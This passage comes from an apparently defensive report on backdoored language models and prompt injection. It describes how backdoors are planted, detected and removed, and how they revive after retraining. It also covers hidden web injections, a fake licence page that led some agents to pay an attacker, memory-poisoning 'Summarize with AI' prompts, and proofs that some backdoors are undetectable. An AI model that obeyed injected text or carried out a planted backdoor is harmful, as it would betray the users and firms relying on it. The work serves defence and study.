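In 2024, Anthropic published a simpler idea in a post called *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. A probe here is a small calculation on the model's activations, the numbers that pass through it as it processes text. The researchers used a few generic questions to find a direction *v* in the activations that separates good behaviour from bad, without knowing the trigger. If *h*(*x*) is the activation for an input *x*, the probe's score is

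score(*x*) = *h*(*x*) · *v*,

and a high score suggests that the model is about to misbehave. Bullwinkel and colleagues recount that such probes accurately separated normal from triggered behaviour in sleeper agent models.

A probe scores individual inputs rather than a stored model, so researchers need triggered inputs to test it. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026), which uses the 2024 probe as a baseline, gives it 100 triggered prompts and 100 clean ones for each backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues call this requirement unrealistic, and it is for a buyer who wants to check a model before using it. The building firm could instead leave a probe running and stop any payment made while the score is high, without first finding the trigger.

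It is less certain whether the 2024 result extends to other backdoors. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by pushing the models' activations along a direction built from the questions in Anthropic's post. This worked no better than pushing in random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user would not have the trigger. The experiment did not test detection, and a direction can reveal a backdoor without being able to turn it off. But the ICML paper also found that the activation patterns behind backdoors consistently differ from those behind the same bad behaviour without a trigger, so a probe built from generic examples of bad behaviour might miss some backdoors.

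### Comparison with a trusted copy

A defender who also has the original model can look for what changed. This suits the many models that consist of a known original plus an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour. The most common type of adapter is LoRA. An adapter can carry a backdoor while changing less than 1% of the model's weights.

*LoRA-Patch* (2026) compares the directions in a model's activations associated with refusing a request, before and after someone adds an adapter. On Llama 3.1 8B, a clean adapter moved these directions moderately, while five backdoored adapters moved them much further. The method needs neither the trigger nor any poisoned examples.

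The test separates all six adapters correctly, but only one of them is clean. Even if a cut-off between the two groups gives no false alarm on that adapter, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 95%. A clean adapter for another task might move the refusal directions as far as a backdoor does. The experiment justifies testing the idea on hundreds of clean adapters, but a firm should not yet accept or reject a model based on it.

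Hughes and colleagues instead compared backdoored models' scores on ordinary tests with those of clean models that had the same fine-tuning. For each type of backdoor, average accuracy on four standard benchmarks differed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, shifted by up to 10 points. They fell for backdoors that suppress refusals and rose for those that make answers negative. Hughes and colleagues suggest that defenders watch for such shifts, but this requires a clean model with the same fine-tuning. Few buyers have one, and the defender doesn't get one under the backdoor benchmark's rules.

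*Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026), from the security company CrowdStrike, describes a two-stage method for finding backdoored adapters before a firm deploys them.

### Provenance, signatures and checksums

Comparing the weights is easy, but the result is hard to interpret when the model is supposed to differ from the original. Harabor and colleagues note that the public repository Hugging Face has more than 9,000 models whose names indicate that someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. All of them differ from their originals, so a difference in weights alone cannot show that someone also added a backdoor. The building firm has the same problem with the bookkeeping model, since any fine-tuning changes the weights.

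If the model is supposed to be unmodified, any difference is a warning, even if the firm doesn't understand it. The firm can easily check for differences with a checksum, a short string calculated from a file. With a modern method, changing even one weight gives a different string. The firm compares the checksum of its download with the one the developer published. An attacker who can replace the file might also replace the published checksum, so developers can add a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify.

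This check would catch a Lazarus edit to seven neurons made after the developer signed the file, without needing a trigger or a theory of how backdoors work. Apart from damaged downloads, it gives almost no false alarms, so it largely avoids the base-rate problem. Zeng and colleagues recommend treating weights like code, auditing them before deployment and monitoring them for later changes. Microsoft similarly calls for protecting a model's integrity from development to deployment.

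A valid signature shows who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since. The signature would still be valid if poisoned web pages or an employee had put a backdoor in the weights before the developer signed them. For the stranger's bookkeeping model, a matching checksum would prove only that the firm had received what the stranger uploaded.

A full provenance record would cover the model's earlier history, including the original model and its checksum, the data used for fine-tuning, and who ran each stage. The firm could then verify the original model and concentrate its tests on the changes made since. If the bookkeeping skill came as a separate adapter, for example, only the adapter would need close examination. An attacker could write a false history, so the firm can trust the record only as far as it trusts the signatures on it.

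The firm must also test the compressed version it will run, because compression can activate a backdoor. In *AGENTQ*, Liu and Yan (2026) built models that behaved normally at full precision but took the attacker's action on up to 100% of triggered inputs once compressed, even though the file on disk was identical.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can try to remove poisoned data before training, for example by flagging text to which a language model assigns unusually low probability, since a strange trigger phrase may stand out. This works less well when the trigger is an ordinary word, a style of writing or a topic. The poisoned examples in *ToxScreen* that disparage a famous person contain no inserted phrase for a filter to detect, only negative answers about that person.

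False alarms matter less here than in tests of whole models, because discarding a clean document does little harm. In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, the largest training set contained 250 poisoned documents and the equivalent of roughly 155 million clean ones. A filter that caught 90% of the poisoned documents and wrongly removed 1% of the clean ones would discard 225 poisoned documents and about 1.5 million clean ones. The developer would keep 99% of the clean data, and the 25 remaining poisoned documents would probably be too few, since 100 did not produce a working backdoor.

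But an attacker who expected this filter could publish 2,500 documents instead, or write documents that pass it. So filtering makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out. It also helps only whoever trains the model. Hughes and colleagues point out that an attacker inside a company might delete the poisoned data afterwards, leaving an auditor nothing to inspect.

Another defence is designed to work even if some poisoned data gets into training. Antipov (2026), in *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован*, a report in the Russian security press, describes a method that adds several specialised blocks to the model and steers any backdoor into one of them during training. The developer switches that block off before release. In most tests across four families of models, the attack success rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 10%, with little effect on ordinary answers. The building firm could not use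 this method on a downloaded model that was already trained, because it has to be applied during training.

### What further training removes

A firm that wants to keep a model it suspects of having a backdoor can train it further on clean examples. This is the cheapest remedy, but it has worked poorly. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, fine-tuned Llama 2 models on 200 clean examples. On the 7-billion-parameter model, backdoors that made the model refuse ordinary requests worked an average of 82.0% of the time before this training and 82.7% afterwards, across five kinds of attack.

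Fine-tuning did remove most of the backdoor in Zhan and colleagues' experiments, probably because they trained on many examples of software work, which changed the weights far more than 200 general examples would. The type of training may matter too, since *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned with LoRA often keep their backdoors.

Further training can also fail to remove a backdoor or make the model worse. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text. In one set of tests, fine-tuning on clean data left the attack success rate above 83% for five of six backdoors. In another, it cut one backdoor's success rate to 0.2%, but the model's score on ordinary questions fell from 83.6 to 8.7. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that in the original sleeper agent experiments, training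 against inputs meant to provoke bad behaviour made the backdoors harder to detect.

### Cutting a backdoor out of the weights

Other methods try to find and remove the part of the model that contains the backdoor. Pruning, which deletes parts of the network, gave mixed results in *ToxScreen*. Removing half of the model's attention heads cut the success rate of the backdoors that suppress refusals from about 21% to 10%, while the model kept around three-quarters of its score on a general knowledge test. The backdoors that turn answers negative were much harder to remove. They worked 61% to 81% of the time after the heaviest pruning, up from 46%, even though the models then did no better than chance on the knowledge test.

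Li and Kim's method is more selective. They make several copies of the suspect model and plant a different backdoor of their own in each. They also train a matching set of copies on clean data only. For each pair *i*, they calculate

Δᵢ = weights of the copy with the new backdoor − weights of the clean-trained copy.

Both copies start from the same suspect model, so comparing them largely cancels out any backdoor it already has and shows where the model stores a new one. Li and Kim look for components that change strongly and in the same direction across the pairs, assuming the unknown backdoor uses them too. They reset those components in the suspect model, then fine-tune it briefly on 200 clean examples. The table gives attack success rates averaged over five kinds of attack.

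| Llama 2 model and backdoor | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Li and Kim's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, changes sentiment | 28.2% | 30.0% | 2.1% |
| 13 billion, changes sentiment | 52.4% | 52.2% | 3.2% |
| 7 billion, refuses requests | 82.0% | 82.7% | 6.7% |
| 13 billion, refuses requests | 84.8% | 87.8% | 26.5% |

This is a large improvement, and the repair required neither the trigger nor a clean original model. But the refusal backdoor in the larger model still worked about a quarter of the time, which would be far too often for an agent that makes payments. The repaired models mostly recovered their ordinary abilities, but on one test of school mathematics, a clean 7-billion-parameter model scored 23.0%, the backdoored one 13.6% and the repaired one only 17.6%.

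Antipov reported three methods in November 2026: Li and Kim's, the separate block used during training, and one that removes suspect directions from an adapter by calculation alone. According to Antipov, the last cut the attack success rate from nearly 100% to under 10% and kept most of what the adapter had learned.

Later that month, Fu and Gao (2026) tested in *Suppression Is Not Erasure* whether methods like these remove a backdoor or only suppress it. They used adapters for models of up to 7 billion parameters. In their main test, removing a single direction from each part of the adapter cut attack success from 60.4% to zero. They then briefly retrained repaired models on five poisoned examples. After one pass through the examples, attack success was 91.7% to 100% for most repair methods, including the adapter method that Antipov reported and the repair in *LoRA-Patch*. Attack success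 was still zero after one pass in a model that had never had the backdoor, so the repaired models must have kept some trace of it.

After a second pass through the poisoned examples, the clean model had also fully learned the backdoor. Anyone able to retrain the firm's model on such examples could therefore plant a new backdoor almost as quickly as they could revive an old one. If no one can change the model's weights, a silenced backdoor may be safe enough. Further training is riskier, because Fu and Gao did not test whether ordinary data could revive the backdoor. In tests on small models, their own method kept the attack success rate at zero after the first pass, but the rate rose to about 43% after the second.

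A firm can be sure of removing a backdoor from an adapter by deleting the whole adapter, which leaves exactly the original model. The building firm would lose the bookkeeping skill, but it could check the original model against the developer's signature and train a new adapter on examples its own staff had read. That would probably cost less than proving that a repair had worked.

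## What has been seen outside the laboratory

Most of the attackers described so far have been researchers, contestants or programs. Before paying for a safer assistant, the building firm would want to know how often criminals attack agents like its own, and how often they succeed. There is now a fair amount of field evidence on prompt injection, but hardly any on backdoored models. Most of the prompt injection evidence consists of counts of hostile text rather than of losses.

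### Hidden instructions on the public web

The most detailed count is in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026). The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). These addresses made up about half of an October 2025 snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, then reviewed the matches by hand, judging similar ones as a group.

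More than half of the matches were false alarms, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. The other 12,075 were real injections. They appeared on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about 1 in 124,000 pages and 1 in 87,000 hosts. An agent doesn't visit pages at random, so these rates don't measure its chance of encountering an injection. Rates were generally lower on the most popular sites, but higher than usual on some well-known job and shopping sites.

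Site operators had placed 80.6% of the injections on their own sites. Another 17.6% were in material that platforms host for others, such as job advertisements. Only 220 injections (1.8%) came from people posting comments or similar content on someone else's site, a situation that benchmarks such as StakeBench simulate.

To study what the injections were for, the team added 3,312 more from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. The table covers all 15,387 injections. Some had more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than the total.

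| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it output nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop the reuse of personal data or copyrighted content | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the task, with no clear aim | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Khodayari and colleagues class the first row as offensive, which probably overstates the threat to users. They found that the main targets were programs that collect web content in bulk. A site owner who makes such a program output random numbers may only want it to leave the site. The more dangerous injections were rare. Thirteen were aimed at stealing data and 157 at making the AI system run commands, some of them destructive.

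About 87% of the injections were invisible to a person looking at the page. Many were in parts of a page that browsers never display, and others used tiny or low-contrast text. Injections also tended to stay in place. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then.

54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections, and Khodayari and colleagues suggest that defenders concentrate on those. But the team had searched for 3,963 known phrases, so the injections it found were bound to resemble one another. The search would have missed unfamiliar wording, most other languages, text inside images, and sites that show hostile text only to AI agents. It would also have missed an invoice with a false account number, which would contain none of the phrases. The true number of injections is therefore higher, but nobody knows by how much.

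### Hostile text and actual victims

An injection found on a page may never have worked. Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 such injections by asking 13 models to summarise the pages, giving each model four forms of each page. The models followed the injection in 81 of the 5,200 runs (1.6%).

Models followed 3.9% of injections when the page arrived as plain text and 1.1% when it arrived as HTML, the code that describes a page's layout. HTML can show that the page's author hid a sentence from human readers, and plain text loses that information. The HTML figure is partly misleading because about a fifth of the HTML runs failed, many because the page was too long for the model. Small models given plain text did worst, following 8% of injections. In six runs, a model recognised the injection but still followed it.

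These rates are far below those in the contests, where skilled people wrote attacks for particular tasks. They also come from models without tools, so a successful attack could make a model output random numbers instead of a summary, but could not make it transfer money.

Google searched several Common Crawl snapshots, each with 2 to 3 billion pages, for prompt injections. Most of those it found were pranks, self-promotion or attempts to keep AI systems away. A small number tried to steal data or make an assistant delete the user's files. Google judged these attempts crude and thought the file-deleting ones were unlikely to succeed. Most of them seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual site owners.

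Injections that Google classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Khodayari and colleagues note that Google gives no estimate of how common injections are, which makes the increase hard to interpret. A rise from 25 cases to 33 would also be 32%, and could easily be chance. Other reports also suggest an increase, however. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes evidence that the security firm Forcepoint published in the same week as Google's. In August 2026, Underhill reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

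Criminals have also tried to make agents pay them. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that the security firm Zscaler found. In one, a fake page of software documentation told coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, payable to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. The sum is small enough that many owners might let an agent spend it without asking. The attacker also used the site to try to cheat human programmers.

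Zscaler ran its own agent on the page in a closed test environment with 26 models, and four made the payment. The other campaign impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged the fake site legitimate when they had nothing to compare it with, but the fake site fooled none of the models when Zscaler also supplied the real one. As with the travel refund in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's example, the agent was much safer when it could check the claim.

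Mascellino reports no victims of either campaign. The web surveys could not have found any, because they examined pages rather than the agents that visited them. Unlike the contests, the surveys help estimate how much hostile text agents might encounter, but they do not measure how often that text causes losses.

### Flaws in products that people use

Researchers' attacks on real products give a closer view of what could happen to a customer. In June 2025, the security firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using the email, files and chats its user can open. An attacker could send the user an email containing hidden instructions. When the user later asked a related question, Copilot might retrieve the email, follow the instructions and put private information into a web address. The user's software would then contact that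 address automatically, sending the information to the attacker. The user did not have to click on anything.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers before the disclosure and said no customers were affected. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) calls it the first real-world attack of its kind on a language-model product. "Real-world" here means that researchers attacked a product in everyday use, not that a criminal stole anything. Blocking the automatic request would have stopped this leak even if Copilot had still obeyed the email, which shows why it helps to limit what a fooled model can do.

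Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes a flaw from July 2026 that let the firm Manifold Security take control of Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's assistant for the Chrome browser, without fooling the model. The assistant can read a user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar, and it has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks. It did not check that the click was real, so any other extension in the same browser could start one of these tasks. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, or critical for users who had allowed the assistant to act without asking.

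This was also a demonstration rather than a criminal attack, and a victim would first have had to install a hostile extension. Training the model to resist injected text would not have helped, because the task reached the model as a request from the user. The fix belongs in the ordinary code of the agent's own extension, which must confirm that a click came from a person. Prompt injection benchmarks would miss this kind of flaw because they test how the agent responds to what it reads, not how its software receives commands.

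### Hostile text that stays in memory

Many assistants keep notes on a user's preferences and past work, which their software adds to the prompt in later sessions. Memory poisoning means getting false facts or instructions into those notes. The attacker's text might arrive in a document, web page, link or something the user pastes in. Once it is in memory, the model may treat it as the user's own wish, long after the original source has left the prompt.

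Microsoft illustrates the danger with a hypothetical case based on flaws that researchers Johann Rehberger, Håkon Måløy and Gal Zror reported to it. A user opens a shared document containing hidden instructions, and the assistant processes it without doing anything unusual. Days later, a message in an unrelated conversation triggers the instructions, and the assistant writes the attacker's text into its memory. From then on, the attacker receives every update to the user's schedule.

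The account mentions no victims. Microsoft says Microsoft 365 Copilot now screens text for injections before saving it, and checks whether each explicit change to memory matches the user's request. It also records changes in a log that a company's security staff can search. The log is useful because the harm may appear weeks after the document arrived, when nobody remembers opening it.

Memory can make even a weak attack worthwhile. Suppose that an attempt has a chance *p* of getting a false note into memory, that the assistant works *n* more sessions before someone deletes the note, and that the note affects a share *u* of them. On average, one attempt then affects

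*p* × *n* × *u* sessions.

With invented values of a 1% chance of success, 200 sessions and one half, each attempt affects one session on average. Without memory, the average would be 0.01 sessions, so memory multiplies the number of sessions affected by 100.

Ordinary companies already use this method to advertise. In a separate report, Microsoft describes "Summarize with AI" buttons that open the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for a summary, but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different such prompts from 31 companies, all of them real businesses, in industries that included health and finance. Free tools make these buttons easy to add to a website.

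This attack falls between direct and indirect injection. The attacker writes the text, but the user's click submits it as the user's own request. A model trained to prioritise its user's instructions over those in outside documents may therefore give the advertisement the priority meant for the user. If the accounts manager at the building firm clicked such a button on a supplier's website, the assistant might favour that supplier for months.

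Microsoft counted attempts, whether or not they worked. Success depended on the assistant and changed over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce some behaviours reported earlier. The count is still better evidence of real use than the laboratory demonstrations, because businesses were sending these prompts to the public. It also includes links in email, which a search of public web pages would miss.

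### Harmful files are not the same as hidden behaviour

There is much less evidence about tampered models, and reports often confuse harmful code in a model's file with hidden behaviour in its weights. Some older file formats for models, including Python's pickle format, can hold code as well as weights. The computer runs that code when it loads the file, before the model processes any input. In 2024, the security firm JFrog reported about 100 models with harmful code of this kind on Hugging Face, though some may have been researchers' experiments. JFrog called the result a "silent backdoor", meaning a way into the victim's computer rather than hidden behaviour in the model's weights.

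To guard against harmful code in a model file, a firm can scan the file, load it in a sandbox, or insist on a format such as safetensors, which is designed to store weights without any code. None of these steps affects a backdoor in the weights. If the building firm converted the stranger's bookkeeping model to a safer format, it would remove any harmful code but keep the weights and any backdoor in them.

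Criminals also have a reason not to use backdoors, because a harmful file can give them control of a computer as soon as the victim loads it. They don't have to train a model or wait for a trigger. A backdoor is more useful to an attacker who wants to stay hidden, or whose victims check their files for code.

In November 2026, Microsoft said it had not seen attackers use Lazarus, its weight-editing method, which it was publishing at the time. The statement does not cover other backdoor techniques. According to Pogorelec, a firm that has the original weights can look for such an edit, because it makes large changes in a few places, while ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly.

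### The DeepSeek R1 claim

According to one widely repeated claim, people poisoned DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model from January 2025, by posting jailbreak text in public code repositories. DeepSeek reportedly collected the text as training data, and a short phrase from it later made R1 ignore its safety rules.

This could have happened, since code from public repositories is common in training data and Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents. But text in a handful of repositories might have needed many copies to have an effect. DeepSeek published R1's weights but not its training data, so outsiders cannot check whether it included the text.

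A phrase that appears to unlock the model has at least two other possible explanations. If the model could search the web during the conversation, it might have found the repository and followed the text there, which would be prompt injection. The phrase might also be an ordinary jailbreak that would have worked even if nobody had ever posted it. Hughes and colleagues ran into this problem with a safety classifier that almost any random candidate could fool.

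Because R1's weights are public, researchers can test these explanations. They could run the model without internet access, compare the phrase with similar ones that nobody had posted, and try the same phrases on a DeepSeek model that predates the posts. If only the posted phrase worked, and only on the later model, training on the planted text would be the likely cause. Without such a comparison, the claim is plausible but the evidence for it is anecdotal.

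Even if the claim were true, the agent would not be acting against its user, because the person who types the phrase wants the model to break its rules. To harm the building firm in this way, an attacker would need to plant a behaviour that worked against the person using the model.

### What the US House report alleges

In a 20 November 2026 report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China, the two Republican chairmen warn American companies against relying on Chinese open-weight models. They compare these models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace.

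The report's five findings mention no actual backdoor. The fifth comes closest, but it describes only a possibility, that the models' behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) lists the investigation's subjects as the models' origins, data and training, how companies obtain them, and whether their developers had copied American models, and the committees' own summary does not present the investigation as a search for backdoors. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) mentions no backdoor either.

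Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes the evidence for the fifth finding. Independent researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects. An assessment by NIST and an American developer found that a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks. Someone had also cut that model's refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%, for an estimated $4,400. The last two points concern people who use a model to attack others, as does the foreword's account of an attacker who breached South Korean banks with a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. None of this is evidence that the developers hid anything in the weights.

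The insecure code is the closest to a backdoor, because the model's behaviour changes with a feature of the request. *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), from the Washington think tank FDD, describes a CrowdStrike study in which DeepSeek's models wrote less secure code when requests mentioned repressed minorities. Arghire's *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (October 2026) reports a similar result for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, whose code was 19% more likely to be hackable when the model was told that the customer was an American defence contractor.

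If 19% is a relative increase, a model that normally wrote hackable code 20% of the time would do so about 24% of the time for the contractor. Backdoors planted in the laboratory usually have a much larger effect, often causing a behaviour that almost never occurred to occur most of the time. A small effect could still matter to a company that uses the model for thousands of programs, and an attacker might prefer a small effect because it is harder to notice.

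The results do not show that anyone planted the behaviour. A model trained to avoid certain political subjects might become less reliable whenever they come up, even if nobody intended it to write bad code. *AI Integrity*, from the US think tank IAPS, distinguishes political bias from backdoors that make a model write insecure code after a trigger phrase, and from secret loyalties, which are planted dispositions to advance someone's interests across many situations without needing a specific trigger. Determining which of these applies would require evidence about the training, such as records, a witness or the poisoned examples. The difference in code quality is a good reason to test the code, no matter what caused it.

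The House report makes a stronger case that companies often do not know which model they are using. According to Bot Mutiny, the report notes that the coding company Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and that the public learned this only after an independent developer identified it. The committees recommend a provenance standard and an "AI bill of materials", which would list a system's components. Both would help against backdoors from any country. The report has a classified annex, so the committees may have evidence that the public cannot see.

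### Few attacks, or poor detection

The shortage of confirmed cases would be reassuring if victims usually noticed an attack and reported it. The number of publicly known cases is roughly

attacks × share that succeed × share that someone notices × share that someone makes public.

A lack of public cases could mean that there have been almost no successful attacks or that there have been hundreds, depending on how good detection is. If each successful attack had a 1% chance of becoming public, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no public cases after *n* successful attacks would be 0.99ⁿ, which stays above 5% until *n* reaches about 300. If each had a 50% chance, the chance of seeing no public cases would fall below 5% after five successful attacks.

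Prompt injection can at least leave evidence, since the hostile text may still be in the mailbox or on the web page. But the bank's records would show an ordinary payment by a trusted assistant, and the building firm might report it as invoice fraud without examining the assistant. A firm that did find the cause might keep quiet to protect its reputation.

Backdoors are even harder to notice because the input that sets one off may look harmless, the trigger may appear only once, and the harm can look like an ordinary model mistake. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, online anonymity also protects people who tamper with software. Because detection is so poor, the lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that backdoors are rare.

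There are also good reasons to think attacks really have been few. Criminals already make money from false invoices and stolen passwords, which need no knowledge of AI. Google points out that, until recently, even a hijacked AI system often could not carry out harmful actions reliably, so attackers had little to gain. It expects attacks to grow as agents become more capable and criminals automate their work. The cost of a backdoor and the long wait for its trigger would probably deter most thieves, though perhaps not a government that wanted access to a particular target.

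Other biases make the threat look larger. Security firms sell protection, so they benefit from publicity about new dangers, and researchers publish attacks that work more often than those that fail. Counting pages can also exaggerate the number of attackers. In the survey by Khodayari and colleagues, one template appeared on 1,463 pages but on only two hosts. The public record therefore probably includes too many demonstrations and leaves out some real losses.

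A firm can investigate incidents more easily if it keeps the agent's full inputs, its tool calls and a checksum of the model it was running. If the agent makes a strange payment, investigators can replay the same inputs several times on the suspect model and on a trusted copy of the original. If both models often make the payment, the inputs are the more likely cause. If only the suspect model does, its weights may have been tampered with, although ordinary fine-tuning can also make a model easier to fool.

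## Why a backdoor is a different risk from an attack through inputs

A fraudster who wants to fool the building firm's assistant with a doctored invoice has to find wording that works. Someone who planted a backdoor in the assistant's model chose the weakness and knows what triggers it, while the firm's testers know neither. This difference in knowledge is the main theoretical reason to treat the two risks separately.

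### What ordinary testing can establish

Testers who look for prompt injections work much as attackers do. They write text, see whether the agent follows it, and revise. If skilled testers fail after thousands of tries, a fraudster with similar skill and money will probably struggle too. But their failure is only weak evidence that the agent has no backdoor, because the person who planted one would already know its trigger and wouldn't have to search for it.

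Suppose that a trigger occurs in one of every billion inputs of the kind the firm tests. If *q* is that rate and *n* is the number of tests, the chance of meeting the trigger at least once is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which is about 0.1% for a million tests.

The firm would need about three billion tests for a 95% chance of meeting it.

If a model passes a million tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about three in a million, but only for inputs like those tested. An attacker sends the backdoor's trigger on purpose, and the model may fail on every input that contains it.

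This arithmetic applies to blind testing. Real triggers are often easier to find, because part of a trigger may be enough to activate the backdoor and some models leak their poisoned examples, as Microsoft showed with its scanner. A backdoor also gives an attacker less of an advantage while ordinary weaknesses remain easy to find. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, an attacker with no secret knowledge typically needed a few dozen tries to hijack Gemini 2.5 Pro, and could then reuse the text that worked. Knowing a trigger would have saved that attacker little effort, but it would save much more against a model that resisted thousands of attempts.

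### Proofs that some backdoors are undetectable

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that in some settings no practical test can find a backdoor. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. The company then sells this service to applicants.

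They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the tampered model from an honestly trained one. What they can prove depends on what the bank can examine.

If the bank sees only the model's answers, the company can plant an undetectable backdoor in any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories). It adds a component that checks whether one part of an application is a valid digital signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, this component determines the answer; otherwise, the original model does. The backdoored model therefore differs from the original only on signed applications, so the bank would have to forge a signature to find a difference. Even someone who has seen many signed applications cannot produce a new one. Like most modern cryptography, the proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

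A bank that can read the weights might notice the extra component. Goldwasser and colleagues give two constructions for this harder case, both limited to networks with one hidden layer of randomly chosen features. The company uses the agreed data and training method, and cheats only when it generates the random numbers. Even with the weights and training data, the bank cannot detect this unless it can solve mathematical problems that experts believe are intractable. But the company activates the backdoor by adding the same key to every input, so anyone who sees one application before and after the change can work out the key by subtraction.

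*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to any neural network whose developer has scrambled it with indistinguishability obfuscation. This cryptographic technique rewrites programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically. The paper also sketches a version for language models, but describes its constructions as "purely theoretical".

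*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out a serious weakness in one of the 2022 constructions. People without the key can alter inputs more effectively than the person who holds it, so the backdoor gives its owner no advantage. The paper's own construction covers deep networks whose first layer is a fixed table of random numbers that compresses the input. Honestly trained networks of this type already contain pairs of very different inputs that the network treats as nearly identical, but nobody can find such pairs efficiently. The dishonest trainer builds the first layer around a pair it already knows. The tampered network has almost the same statistical distribution as an honestly trained one, so even a detector with unlimited computing power can barely tell them apart.

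If the first layer compresses *n* numbers into *m*, a detector's advantage is at most roughly √(*m*/*n*), ignoring smaller factors. Keeping that limit to 1% would require a first layer that shrinks its input about 10,000-fold.

| Result | Networks covered | What the defender may examine | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022 | Any classifier | Answers only | One-way functions exist |
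| The same paper | One hidden layer of random cosine features | Weights and training data | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| The same paper | One hidden layer of random ReLU units | Weights and training data | A statistical problem, sparse PCA, is hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network that its developer has scrambled | Weights | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
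| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and tightly controlled later layers | Weights, with unlimited computing power | None for undetectability; lattice problems are hard, so that others cannot find the same weakness |

The 2022 paper also proves that a developer can convert any network into a slightly larger one that gives the same answers and does not change under further training by gradient descent, the usual training method. A buyer could not train a backdoor out of such a network. But a buyer who tried to train the model for a new task, such as bookkeeping, and saw no change would have good reason to be suspicious.

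### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

Their simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers, wrapping round at some maximum as a clock does. It gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. Instead of asking it for *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u* and has the program calculate

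(*x* + *u*) + (*y* − *u*).

This takes three operations, and all three are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats the calculation 101 times with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, that answer is right about 99% of the time. The user does not learn which inputs were bad. A trigger stops working because the program no longer receives all of it.

The proofs show that the method works for machine learning models when the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, or follow one of a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. A major strength of the proofs is that they assume nothing about the suspect model. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such methods could one day work on real models.

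An invoice assistant doesn't fit the pattern, because nobody has shown how to split "pay whatever is due" into random requests whose answers combine into the right payments. The firm could use software to reword each invoice before the model reads it, to try to break up any trigger, but an attacker could choose a trigger that survives rewording, such as a topic. The 2022 paper identified the same weakness in a defence that adds random noise to inputs, since an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that still works despite it.

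### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A monitor on a working agent has an easier job than an auditor with a stored model, because the monitor sees the suspicious input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this situation as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest function *f* and the distribution that its inputs come from.
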